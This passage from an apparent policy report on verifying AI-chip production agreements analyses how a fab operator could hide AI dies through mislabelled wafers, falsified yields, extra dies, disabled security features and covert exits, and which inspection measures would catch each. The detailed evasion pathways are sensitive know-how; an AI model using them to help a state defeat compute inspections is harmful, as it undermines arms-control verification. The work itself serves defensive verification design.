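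Falsified yield defeats exit monitoring at the fab in a way that the other pathways can't. The hidden dies leave on declared wafers in declared shipments, next to the 25 dies that the operator reports as good. They are separated only when the wafer is cut, so if that happens at another site, inspectors have to monitor the exits there too.

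## Mislabelled products and undeclared designs

If inspectors account for every position on every AI wafer, the operator can't understate its yield, but this check covers only the wafers declared as AI wafers. The operator can still start every wafer openly, report its machine hours and scrap truthfully, and lie only about what the wafers are. To hide 100,000 AI dies a year, the operator of the reference fab would have to mislabel about 3,570 of the 540,000 wafers declared as other products.

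The wafers in this pathway stay in the accounts as saleable products from start to finish, whereas product wafers falsely booked as test wafers drop out of the product count.

| What the operator makes | What it records | What remains true |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chip | A phone processor or another unrestricted chip | Wafer starts, machine hours and scrap |
| A declared AI chip without a required security feature | A compliant AI chip | The same, and the number of AI chips |
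| A small extra die printed beside a declared one | Only the declared die | Wafer starts, machine hours and scrap |
| A declared design for a hidden buyer | The same design for another customer | Everything inside the fab |

### An AI chip with a phone chip's name

The operator could create a product code for a phone processor in the MES and give it the AI chip's route, recipes and masks. Workers on the floor would see an ordinary product, and only some planners, mask staff and test engineers would need to know what it really was. The operator could also process the wafers as AI chips and use the MES to change each lot's product name at the end.

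AI chips labelled as phone processors can be recognised on the wafer by their size. By the formula used earlier, a wafer holds about 63 dies of 814 mm² but about 640 dies of 100 mm², a plausible size for a phone processor. The larger die measures roughly 26 by 31 millimetres and the smaller one perhaps 10 by 10, so anyone who looks at the printed grid can tell them apart.

Counting exposures would not distinguish an AI wafer from a phone wafer, because six or eight phone chips fit into one exposure and both wafers need a similar number of exposures per layer. The masks would, since an AI chip's mask carries a single large pattern and a phone chip's mask repeats a small one. Wafer testing also leaves evidence, because the probes have to land on the contact pads of one particular design. A phone chip's probe card and test program are therefore useless for an AI wafer.

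An operator would therefore do better to label the AI chip as another large chip, such as a network switch or a graphics processor for games. Inspectors would then have to look at the memory interface. AI chips use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack in the H100's generation has 1,024 data lines, which require dense blocks of circuitry and contacts along the edges of the die. A phone processor typically has 64 data lines to its memory, and a gaming chip uses a different kind of memory that requires different circuitry.

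Inspectors can settle most remaining doubts by having a sampled die imaged. A laboratory strips the die layer by layer, photographs each layer and compares the images with the design registered under the product's name. Inspectors can use rejects for this, because a dead die has the same pattern as a working one and the operator loses nothing by giving it up.

A state could try to avoid these checks by claiming that the wafers hold secret military chips and refusing to let anyone image them. Unless an agreement limits such refusals, "classified" would be the most useful false label for a cheater. The agreement could require the state to show inspectors the die grid and the position of the memory interface even on classified wafers, since these reveal little about a circuit.

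Recording AI wafers as phone wafers also means the operator must account for phone chips that do not exist. At a 90.5 per cent yield, 3,570 wafers of phone chips would give about two million good ones, and the operator has to claim that somebody received them. Inspectors might never check that claim under an agreement limited to AI chips, but a foreign phone company would notice if the fab booked the wafers to its account.

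### Sampling from the operator's list

Unlike a ghost lot, a mislabelled lot appears on the operator's list, under a false name, so any random draw from that list could select it. The operator can't take it off the list without leaving a gap in the wafer balance.

The 3,570 wafers fill 143 lots, among about 21,600 lots a year that are declared as other products. Inspectors would need to examine about 450 of these lots a year, or 38 a month, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 143. If the fab hid only 10,000 dies, which fill fifteen lots, inspectors would need to examine about 3,900 lots a year for the same chance of finding one.

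Looking at a wafer's grid of dies takes seconds, so inspectors could instead install their own camera to photograph every wafer at one step. At low resolution, the pictures would show die size and little else. The camera would make the smaller scheme as visible as the larger one, as long as every wafer has to pass it and the operator hasn't divided its AI processor into small dies.

Without a camera, inspectors need to reach a selected carrier quickly, because a fab full of genuine phone wafers can easily supply a substitute. As with ghost lots, the fab should hand over its lot list in advance, and inspectors should look at every wafer in the carrier and check its mark.

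### Chips without their security features

An agreement may require AI chips to contain a feature that helps enforcement, such as a lock or a way to verify the chip's location. The United States has considered a similar requirement for exports. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require location verification in exported AI chips within 180 days and have two government departments study stronger features, such as protection against tampering.

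A fab could report the correct number of AI chips but make 100,000 of them without the feature, which would put those chips outside the agreement's control. It could do this by changing the wiring. Designers often correct a fault by replacing only a few masks, and the same kind of change could disconnect a lock. Mask control or images of the wiring layers might reveal it. A simpler method is to skip the step at wafer test that loads a secret key or switches the feature on. The chip would still look normal under a microscope, and only a functional test by the inspectors would show that the feature doesn't respond.

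*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this sort of compromise, introduced during design, manufacture or packaging and repeated across a whole production run, as the more serious threat from a state. It says hardware can't be expected to withstand a state's laboratories, so an attack should leave evidence that inspectors could find by examining chips, cutting them open or noticing inconsistencies in a registry. Sampling could detect a compromise repeated across many chips. If 100,000 of the reference fab's 1.7 million good AI dies lacked the feature, a random sample of 50 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 10,000 lacked it, inspectors would need to test about 500 for the same chance.

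A cheater may not need to remove a chip's verification features, however. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that, without a major effort, these features will likely have unfixable design flaws that let users bypass them. It notes that Nvidia's chips lack a dedicated hardware security module, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024 alone. A state could leave a weak feature in place and break it later in its own data centre, where no check at the fab would help. The paper suggests putting verification into separate hardware. This would also spare fab inspectors from proving that every AI die contains the right circuit.

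### An extra die in the mask field

The H100's die leaves at most 44 mm² of a scanner's exposure area unused, in a strip less than two millimetres wide, which is too narrow for a useful AI chip. When the declared product is small, several dies fit in one exposure, and the operator could replace one with an undeclared die. For example, one exposure holds eight phone chips of 8 by 12.5 millimetres. The undeclared die would need the same outline as its neighbours, because the saw that separates the dies cuts in straight lines across the wafer.

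Shared masks are not suspicious in themselves. Companies that need only a few prototypes often share a mask set to split its cost, and fabs also print small test structures alongside the products.

A 100 mm² die is small for an AI processor, but a packaging plant can connect several. If eight of them matched the performance of one H100, the operator would need 800,000 to replace 100,000 large dies. Each wafer would carry 80 hidden dies, about 72 of them working, so the scheme would use about 11,000 wafers a year. That is three times as many as the operator would need by filling whole wafers with large AI dies, but only 2 per cent of the fab's other wafers.

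If a wafer contains hidden chips, inspectors who image one die from it have a seven-in-eight chance of picking a genuine phone chip. Without knowing which wafers contain them, inspectors would need to image about 1,170 randomly chosen dies for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. About 145 fields would be enough if they photographed each complete exposure field in enough detail to compare its eight patterns. The mask would also show that one pattern differs from the other seven. Another sign is that the number of phone chips per wafer falls from 640 to 560. The operator could report the missing eighth as defective, but the test program would then either produce no results for those positions or contain a second set of tests for an undeclared product.

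### Sophgo's orders and Huawei's processor

The best-known example of a false customer label involves TSMC. The United States has restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the press reported that TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC (Evertiq, *Loopholes in US sanctions?*). TSMC notified the Taiwanese and American authorities and began to investigate its supply chain, according to Businessworld's *TSMC Halts Chip Shipments To China's Sophgo Over Huawei Link*.

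Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in Huawei's processor, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo (Taipei Times, 2024). On 27 October 2024, Sophgo said that it complied with all laws and had never done business with Huawei. It also said it had provided a detailed investigation, according to The Edge Malaysia. Reuters could not establish how the chip reached Huawei.

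The US government later put Sophgo on a trade blacklist. In 2025, Reuters' sources said TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, Tweakers reported. An analyst quoted in the article thought TSMC could be liable because the risk of its technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high.

The quantity is uncertain. CSIS estimates that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, while the SemiAnalysis estimate mentioned earlier was a stock of more than 2.9 million dies. If these dies measured about 665 mm², the size that Epoch AI gives for the later Ascend 910C, a wafer would hold about 80 of them. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 41 of those would have no defects. Two million dies would then need about 48,000 wafers, nearly a month of the reference fab's total production, and 2.9 million would need about 70,000, more than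 a month's production.

If the reports are right, TSMC made the design it was given, but the declared customer was not the real one. TSMC started the wafers openly, and nothing suggests it miscounted them. The customer, or someone behind it, may also have misdescribed the chip, though the published accounts don't settle this. A die fast enough to count as a restricted AI chip would have needed an American licence even for Sophgo, because Sophgo is also Chinese.

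TechInsights discovered the TSMC-made chips by taking apart a finished Huawei processor, after the chips had shipped. Inspectors might catch such chips earlier by comparing each sampled die with a library of known designs, including those of companies that are not supposed to be customers. They could also buy finished processors and take them apart, but this wouldn't work if a state put its hidden chips only in guarded data centres. In the TSMC case, the customer apparently deceived the fab, but a cheating fab operator would know the real buyer and could help hide the buyer's identity.

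A later teardown shows that identifying a die's maker is easier than classifying the die. World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了* relays an NBC report from February 2026 that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die, the S60, in a processor from the Chinese company Enflame. TechInsights' preliminary analysis appeared to place it among restricted AI chips, but after NBC asked, TechInsights changed the classification to "to be determined" and then removed it. TSMC said the chip did not meet the criteria, and TechInsights said its analysis was unfinished. An agreement would need a definition of an AI chip that a laboratory can check from the physical die.

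### What foundries have had to check since January 2025

In response to the Huawei discovery, the United States stopped foundries from simply accepting a customer's description of its chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January. It applies to foundries and to OSATs, the outside companies that package and test chips.

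Under the rule, a foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer calls it, if the chip uses the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one and meets certain transistor-count criteria. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the threshold at around 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and on whether the chip includes HBM. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion.

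The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists three original ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as "authorized".
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, which include China, and attests to what the chip can do.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip.

All three routes require attestations and reports to BIS. According to CSIS, foundries must also fill in a vetting form for their design customers and check what designers and packagers tell them about performance. CSIS doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule fully.

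"Authorized" status was meant to be temporary, for designers that had not yet been approved. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026, and lets applicants count as authorized for 180 days after that.

A stricter form of the rule was in force in late 2026. BIS (2026) announced a new regulation on 15 November, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent AI chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the regulation took effect on 19 November and also narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry presumption. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026),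 designers with a parent company in China and certain other countries can no longer use the packaging routes and must be approved or authorized themselves.

The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, writes that the US restrictions are meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. Huawei allegedly did something similar. The restrictions also affect honest designers. Holland & Knight points out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that companies based in Israel can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

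TSMC reportedly held back several shipments while it checked its customers. UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* cites a Reuters report that TSMC told affected Chinese customers to pause orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless they had an American licence. TSMC declined to comment on the reports and said it would follow the rules.

Under an agreement on chip production, inspectors could borrow the rule's presumption and treat every large advanced die as an AI chip until the fab's operator proves otherwise, so giving a chip a false name would gain nothing. They would have to apply the transistor threshold to the finished package, because small dies packaged together could each fall below it. At the H100's density, a 100 mm² die has only about 10 billion transistors, so eight of them would each pass as harmless. The rule's paperwork is less useful against a cheating state, because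 the foundry collects the evidence, and both it and the designer may answer to that state's government.

Independent testing would be a better model. A rule that BIS issued in January 2026 requires exporters that want to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China to have a third party in the United States test the chips' performance, according to the Federal Register. An inspectorate could likewise have a neutral laboratory check a sampled chip against its label.

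### Printing a chip's history onto its masks

A much older proposal would build the proof into the chip. In Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, the aim is to help a foundry's owner catch employees who tamper with a customer's design or copy it. The foundry fits its computers with a trusted platform module, a security chip that can sign records, and logs the design's path to the masks:

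1. The module takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the customer's design file.
2. Engineers adjust the design to suit the fab's machines, and the computer records each edit with the engineer's login, the workstation and the time.
3. Another computer converts the design into the patterns for individual masks and adds a summary of their geometry.
4. The mask printer adds a serial number for the production run and prints the forensic data onto the masks.

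Each new fingerprint depends on the one before it:

*new fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint + new record)*

Nobody can change an early record without changing everything after it. The designer receives signed copies along the way and can repeat the calculation.

The scanner then prints the mark on every chip along with the circuit. The mark can be a small pattern in an unused area, which a laboratory reads with an imaging method that leaves the chip intact. The designer can instead include a row of memory bits with gaps in their wiring, and the mask closes the gaps in the bits that should read as 1. Anyone can then read the mark through one of the chip's pins. Bloom and colleagues estimate that three log entries would take 936 transistors per mask, a negligible number on a modern AI chip.

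If Sophgo's masks had carried such a mark, TechInsights could have passed the serial number to TSMC, which could have looked up the order. The mark would not have prevented the order, because it identifies the file the foundry received but not who the chips were really for.

It would do more against the other false labels. An altered wiring layer or an extra die changes the mask's geometry, so the printed mark would no longer match the registered design. An AI chip made under a phone chip's name would carry a mark that leads to the wrong product, or no valid mark. But all chips from one mask set share the same mark, so the mark can't show how many chips the fab printed.

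Bloom and colleagues assume that the fab's owner is honest and that only individual employees cheat. They also accept that a skilled attacker could etch over the mark, and that the mark is useful only if someone examines a suspicious chip. An inspectorate would have to own the security modules, issue the serial numbers and watch the mask printer. Even then, a state could make a second mask set in an undeclared mask shop and copy a genuine mark onto it. Only comparing the chip's circuit with the registered design would expose that.

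The traceability scheme that SEMI reported would be a digital equivalent of the printed mark, because it would also link design files to the final silicon, partly to prevent anyone from substituting one chip for another. Like the mark, it would be weak evidence if the operator controlled all the records.

### Checks that look at the product

Checks that count materials or work do not detect a false label. Wafer-start accounting, utility metering and witnessed scrap destruction would show no discrepancy, because the declared quantities are accurate. The number of wafers leaving the fab would also match the declared shipment, so exit monitoring would miss the mislabelling unless the guards opened the boxes and looked at the die grid. It could still be noticed at packaging, where it would be hard to explain why a "phone chip" needs HBM.

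Sampling is the strongest measure against a false product name or an extra die, provided that inspectors compare the silicon with the label and don't just read the lot number. They would find a missing security feature only if they also ran the chip. Mask control works if inspectors check every mask in the fab, because a register limited to masks for AI chips would omit those the operator has registered as something else. Auditors of tool logs might notice a "phone chip" made with the recipes of an AI product, but they would find no mismatch in its name, because the manufacturing execution system (MES) and the machines would both record the false one.

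Ilhan and colleagues, who would make checks stricter for more critical chips, face the same difficulty. Their approach saves effort when the threat is sabotage of important chips. But an operator who mislabels AI wafers will hide them among the products inspectors examine least, so the basic check of die size has to cover every product.

None of the eight measures at the fab detects a false customer, because the wafers, masks and design all match the operator's declaration. If someone later finds the chip in the wrong data centre, inspectors can use a die ID registry to trace its ECID to the order and the company that placed it.

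## Getting hidden dies out of the fab and into working chips

A wafer hidden from the count can't be used until someone takes it out of the fab, tests it, cuts it into dies and packages the dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The operator may control everything inside the fab, but these later steps usually involve other sites and companies, some of them abroad.

### Three ways out of the building

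The operator's exit depends on which lie it has already told. The table is an inference from how each pathway works.

| Pathway | What has to leave | Likely exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost lots and after-hours runs | Whole wafers that appear in no account | An undeclared shipment, or a box of "used" test wafers |
| Split lots and inflated scrap | Good wafers that the records call scrap | The scrap stream, or an undeclared shipment if scrap may leave only as fragments |
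| Falsified yield | Good dies marked as dead, still on declared wafers | A declared shipment of AI wafers |
| Mislabelled products | AI wafers with another product's name | A declared shipment under a false name |

Test wafers make good cover for ghost wafers because so many leave the fab. On the earlier estimate, the reference fab sends about 11,000 test wafers a month to reclaimers, so 300 ghost wafers would add less than 3 per cent to the number shipped.

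The hidden cargo is also small. A year's 100,000 good dies take up 143 lots, which leave in about twelve boxes a month, and one van could carry the whole year's boxes in a single trip. Out of their boxes, the wafers would make a stack less than three metres high.

Cutting the wafers inside the fab makes the cargo even smaller. An 814 mm² die weighs about 1.5 grams at full wafer thickness, so 100,000 of them weigh about 150 kilograms. Over 250 working days, an employee could remove them all by carrying out 400 dies, or 600 grams, a day in a bag.

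### What a monitor at the gate can see

Baker's proposal to continuously monitor a fab's perimeter comes from the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Baker describes how the two countries watched three missile assembly sites. Thirty monitors lived and worked nearby and never had to go inside. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors and lights, covered the perimeter. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few designated exits, and only with advance notice. The rules also banned open underground passages and required notice before a helicopter or crane arrived.

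Much of the approach used to monitor missiles would work at a fab. The ban on passages would cover wafer bridges as well as tunnels, and a fence would force the operator to move everything through a few gates. But wafers are small, so monitors would also have to search people, cars and parcels, which the missile monitors could ignore.

Inspectors would also have to look inside the boxes, because weighing them would not show what the wafers are. The reference fab finishes about 48,500 wafers a month. Including the test wafers sent to reclaimers, about 2,380 boxes leave the site each month, or about eighty a day, so a team of thirty could weigh every box and read its label. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so weighing would reveal an extra one in a half-empty box.

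Inspectors could look for hidden wafers by opening boxes as they leave the fab, in a small clean booth to keep dust off the wafers. Suppose the hidden wafers leave in full boxes with false labels, and an inspector who opens one always recognises them. If inspectors open one box in fifty, they have about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 143 boxes of hidden wafers that leave in a year. If only 10,000 dies are hidden, they fill fifteen boxes, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. Opening one box in five, about sixteen a day, would raise that chance above 95 per cent. These checks disturb production much less than opening carriers on the fab floor, but inspectors have only one chance to catch a hidden lot at the gate, compared with three months to find it on the floor.

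The operator should not be able to swap boxes after learning which ones the inspectors will open. Baker suggests that data centres and chip stores hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that an operator can't always claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector wants. A fab could follow the same rule by listing each outgoing box a day ahead and keeping it in a sealed room until the inspectors have chosen.

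None of this exposes falsified yield, because the hidden dies leave on declared wafers. Monitors would have to follow those wafers to where they are cut into dies.

### Turning a die into a chip

A bare AI die can't run a large AI system because it lacks the fast memory to hold the data it needs. Packaging plants usually connect the die to memory using CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's packaging technology. The plant places one or more logic dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring and vertical connections through it. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board that connects the chip to the rest of the computer.

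The operator must have the memory before it starts turning hidden dies into working chips. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. If the operator sends out 100,000 hidden dies a year at a steady rate, 17,000 to 23,000 are in that process at any moment. Inspectors with access to packaging plants could look for them there. Hidden chips would also take up time on test equipment. A Blackwell processor reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as one from the previous generation (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

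A Blackwell processor combines two dies with eight HBM stacks, so 100,000 hidden Blackwell dies would make 50,000 processors and need 400,000 stacks. The H100 uses one die and five working stacks, so the same number of dies would need 500,000 stacks.

Packaging and memory are scarcer than the dies. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. It also estimates that memory accounted for 63 per cent of those companies' spending on chip components at the end of 2025, and logic dies for 13 to 14 per cent. An operator that hides 100,000 logic dies therefore still has to find memory worth more than four times as much. The difference in scarcity may narrow, since Epoch AI expects advanced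 logic capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*).

### How much packaging a cheater needs

TSMC's chief executive called its CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Outsiders disagree about how large that capacity is:

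| Source | Estimate of TSMC's capacity, in packaging wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing estimates relayed by TrendForce | Over 106,000 in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) | 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026 |
| TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* | 130,000 at the end of 2026, and 260,000 at the end of 2028 |

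A cheater needs very little packaging capacity. Assuming one packaging wafer holds about fifteen Blackwell-sized processors, making 50,000 processors a year takes about 3,300 packaging wafers, or 280 a month. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity, and far less than the difference between estimates of that capacity. A shortage makes packaging expensive and slow to book, but a state could still reserve a small line for itself.

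The number of plants that could package hidden dies is also growing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production monitoring is feasible partly because TSMC has no rival of comparable scale or yield in this kind of packaging. But TrendForce reports that outside packagers will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity, and TecnoAndroid relays estimates that Intel's competing technology could handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 in 2027. TSMC is still by far the largest, but inspectors would have to cover more plants each year.

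A commercial packager outside the cheating state would probably notice an unexplained order for AI processors, especially as American rules already require packagers to check the transistor count of advanced chips. The state would do better to build a small packaging plant at home. The plant would need specialised machines, which Tom's Hardware reports can take up to eight months to deliver, so inspectors could ask the manufacturers who had ordered them. Secretly building a whole chip supply chain appears very difficult, according to Scher and Thiergart, but a plant for 280 packaging wafers a month is a much smaller project, and the declared fab would already have done the hardest part by making the dies.

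### Counting the memory

HBM production is a better place to count chips than packaging, because only three companies make HBM at scale and each typical AI processor needs a fixed number of stacks. Scher and colleagues list HBM production among the first things an agreement might monitor.

The suppliers already know where most of their output will go. SK Hynix said in late October 2026 that it had sold all its ordinary memory (DRAM) and HBM capacity through 2029 and signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers, according to UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*. Samsung has allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the latest generation, and has long-term agreements with ten large customers, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Micron, the American supplier, has committed over 75 per cent of its fiscal 2027 production and has 26 such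 agreements, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. The contracts also cover ordinary memory, so there are probably fewer HBM buyers than these customer counts suggest.

If the suppliers reported their deliveries to inspectors, the inspectors could compare them with the declared chips:

*HBM stacks delivered = stacks in declared chips + stacks lost in failed packages + growth in stock*

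If the reference fab's 1.7 million good AI dies a year all went into Blackwell-type processors, they would make about 840,000 processors and need 6.7 million memory stacks. The 100,000 hidden dies would need another 400,000, so memory deliveries would be about 6 per cent higher than the declared chips require.

Inspectors can compare how many processors the memory could support with how many the state declares, without knowing the fab's yield. This check works whichever pathway the operator used. It works even if the fab falsified its yield, because a die reported as dead needs just as much memory as a declared one.

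The operator could report the hidden dies as packaging failures, since Epoch AI notes that a failed attempt can ruin both the die and the memory attached to it. But TSMC claims a yield above 98 per cent for its current large packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. If the true yield is 98 per cent, the operator would have to claim about 92.5 per cent to hide 100,000 dies. Inspectors could ask to see the ruined packages before anyone destroys them. Hiding 10,000 dies would lower the claimed yield only to 97.4 per cent, which nobody would notice without counting the failures.

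### Stockpiles, domestic memory and packaging on site

Memory that a state bought before the agreement began would not appear in suppliers' new deliveries. Commercial stocks are already large enough to matter. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's inventory to AI processors and assumes that most of the raw materials for those processors are HBM. If we assume that the memory for one Blackwell processor costs about $3,000, the hidden 50,000 would need $150 million worth, or about a twentieth of that stock.

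Inspectors would therefore also need the suppliers' past sales records and a count of every stock on the first day. HBM stacks are easy to hide. Each is about a centimetre across and weighs about a fifth of a gram, so 400,000 would weigh about 80 kilograms. A stockpile has a limited useful life, though, because a die designed for one generation of HBM generally can't use the next. It may also run out sooner as packages hold more stacks. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's largest packages now hold up to 12 stacks and that TSMC expects up to 24 by 2029.

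The larger gap is a memory maker that answers to the cheating state, as CXMT does in China. Its HBM3E yield, as noted earlier, is reported to be 20 to 30 per cent. Suppose a domestic plant attempts eight million stacks a year and a quarter of them, two million, work. If it claims a yield of 20 per cent, it can declare 1.6 million and keep 400,000, enough for all the hidden dies. Both the real and the claimed yield lie within the reported range. Inspectors would then face the same kind of falsified count at the memory plant as at the fab, so they would have to treat the memory plant as a declared fab and account for its rejects too.

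A state could also avoid the count entirely by using a hidden design that works with ordinary memory. But it would have to develop the design in secret, and the chip would usually be slower for large AI systems.

If chips are packaged at the fab, the wafers don't have to travel to another site. Wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant currently have to fly to Taiwan because all of the company's packaging is there, although it plans to package chips in Arizona too, according to TecnoAndroid. A flight gives inspectors two records to check, the customs declaration and the airline's cargo record. With packaging on site, hidden wafers would avoid both checks, and the 50,000 finished processors could leave among the declared ones.

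Gate monitors still gain something from this, because finished processors are easier to count than dies on a wafer, and the memory now has to come in through the same gate. Inspectors could count memory stacks going in and processors coming out without seeing what happens inside. They could miss memory carried in someone's bag, so they would still need the suppliers' figures.

### A serial number burned into the die

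If inspectors find an AI chip somewhere unexpected, its electronic chip ID (ECID) can help them check whether the fab declared it. The ECID is hard to forge because the tester writes it by permanently blowing tiny fuses. An attacker can later blow more fuses and spoil the number, but can't change it to a number of his choice without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. According to Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, an inspector can read the ECID without opening the package by connecting a standard adapter to test pins on the circuit board.

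Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC almost certainly keeps a record of these identifiers. He wants the company to protect the record now because he worries that smugglers or a state could recruit an insider to delete entries. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, accused of stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process.

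His proposal uses a Merkle tree, which reduces a long list to one short code:

1. The fab uses a hash function to reduce each chip's record to a short code, its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair: *parent = hash(left code + right code)*.
3. It repeats this until a single code remains, called the root.
4. It publishes a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips, and keeps the records private.

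If someone later deletes or edits one record, the list no longer produces the published root. The fab can also prove that a particular chip is on the list without revealing the others. With 3.8 million dies on a year's AI wafers at the reference fab, each proof would need at most 22 codes. The system that lets browsers check website certificates works the same way.

As with the industry's traceability schemes, a published root shows that nobody has altered the list, but not that the list was complete or accurate to begin with. The root would still match if the fab had left out a ghost lot or recorded three good dies as dead.

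That still helps inspectors who find a hidden chip. Because the root commits the operator to a fixed list, the operator can't add the chip to its records overnight and claim it was a declared one that had been stolen. The operator could give a hidden chip the same ECID as a declared one, but inspectors could then go to the declared chip's registered location and find a second chip with the same number.

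Cankaya's version also hides too much for a production agreement. He would keep the size of each batch secret to protect commercial information, but inspectors would need to know, in confidence, how many entries each batch contains. There would also have to be an entry for every position on every AI wafer, so that inspectors could compare the number of entries with their own count of wafers.

### Is advance off-the-books production contrived?

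In a footnote, Cankaya addresses the objection that the original record could be false. He writes that a false record would mean someone made unregistered chips before governments really wanted off-the-books production, and pressured TSMC into helping without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. He calls this "a somewhat contrived threat model".

For the chips he has in mind, he is probably right. A company that made chips in 2023 for foreign customers had little reason to falsify its records in case of a future treaty, and its customers also have delivery records. Publishing a root early would provide a fairly trustworthy list of chips made before an agreement, which would help with the search for old stock.

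His reply doesn't carry over to an agreement in force, because the state then has a reason to hide chips, knows which records inspectors will examine, and can decide what enters the list before the fab publishes each root. The operator may also be a state-backed fab that sells only to buyers the same state controls, whereas a company like TSMC has foreign customers who might notice pressure. Whistleblowers could still expose the scheme, but only a few test engineers need to know about a falsified yield.

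SEMI's account of chip provenance includes independent audits, so that buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word. An inspectorate would also need its own counter on the wafer testers, because an auditor who arrives later can only check the list the operator chose to make.

A state would also have a motive to hide chips before the agreement takes effect, as soon as it thinks a limit is likely. It is therefore harder to be certain about chips made during the negotiations than about those made in 2023, and a root published on the day of signature would come too late to provide assurance about the newer chips. This supports Cankaya's call to publish as soon as possible.

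## Which verification measure catches which pathway

An inspectorate can't run all eight measures at full strength, so it needs to know which ones cover which pathways. In the table, a pathway trips a measure if inspectors who carry out the measure properly would see a discrepancy, and defeats it if they would see nothing wrong. "Depends" means the stated condition determines the result.

| Pathway | Wafer-start accounting | Mask control | Tool and MES log audit | Utility metering | Sampling of wafers | Witnessed scrap destruction | Die ID registry | Exit monitoring |
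|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost lots | Depends: test wafers counted too | Depends: inspectors count exposures | Depends: careless forgery | Defeats | Trips, if drawn from the floor | Defeats | Depends: hidden chip found later | Depends: boxes opened |
| After-hours runs | Depends: test wafers counted too | Depends: inspectors record mask use | Depends: run booked as idle time | Depends: meters on single chambers | Trips, if every room is mapped | Defeats | Depends: hidden chip found later | Depends: every bridge and door watched |
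| Split lots | Defeats | Defeats | Depends: log shows wafer after its scrap date | Defeats | Depends: inspectors open one of two carriers | Trips, if marks and patterns are checked | Depends: hidden chip found later | Depends: scrap leaves only as fragments |
| Inflated scrap | Defeats | Defeats | Depends: final measurements contradict the scrap entry | Defeats | Depends: storage place found | Trips, if marks and patterns are checked | Depends: hidden chip found later | Depends: scrap leaves only as fragments |
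| Falsified yield | Defeats | Defeats | Depends: result edited after the test | Defeats | Depends: rejects retested | Trips, if every die is counted | Depends: chip found and dead dies listed | Defeats |
| Mislabelled products | Defeats | Depends: every mask in the fab checked | Depends: auditors notice AI recipes | Defeats | Trips, if silicon is compared with label | Defeats | Depends: hidden chip found later | Depends: boxes opened |

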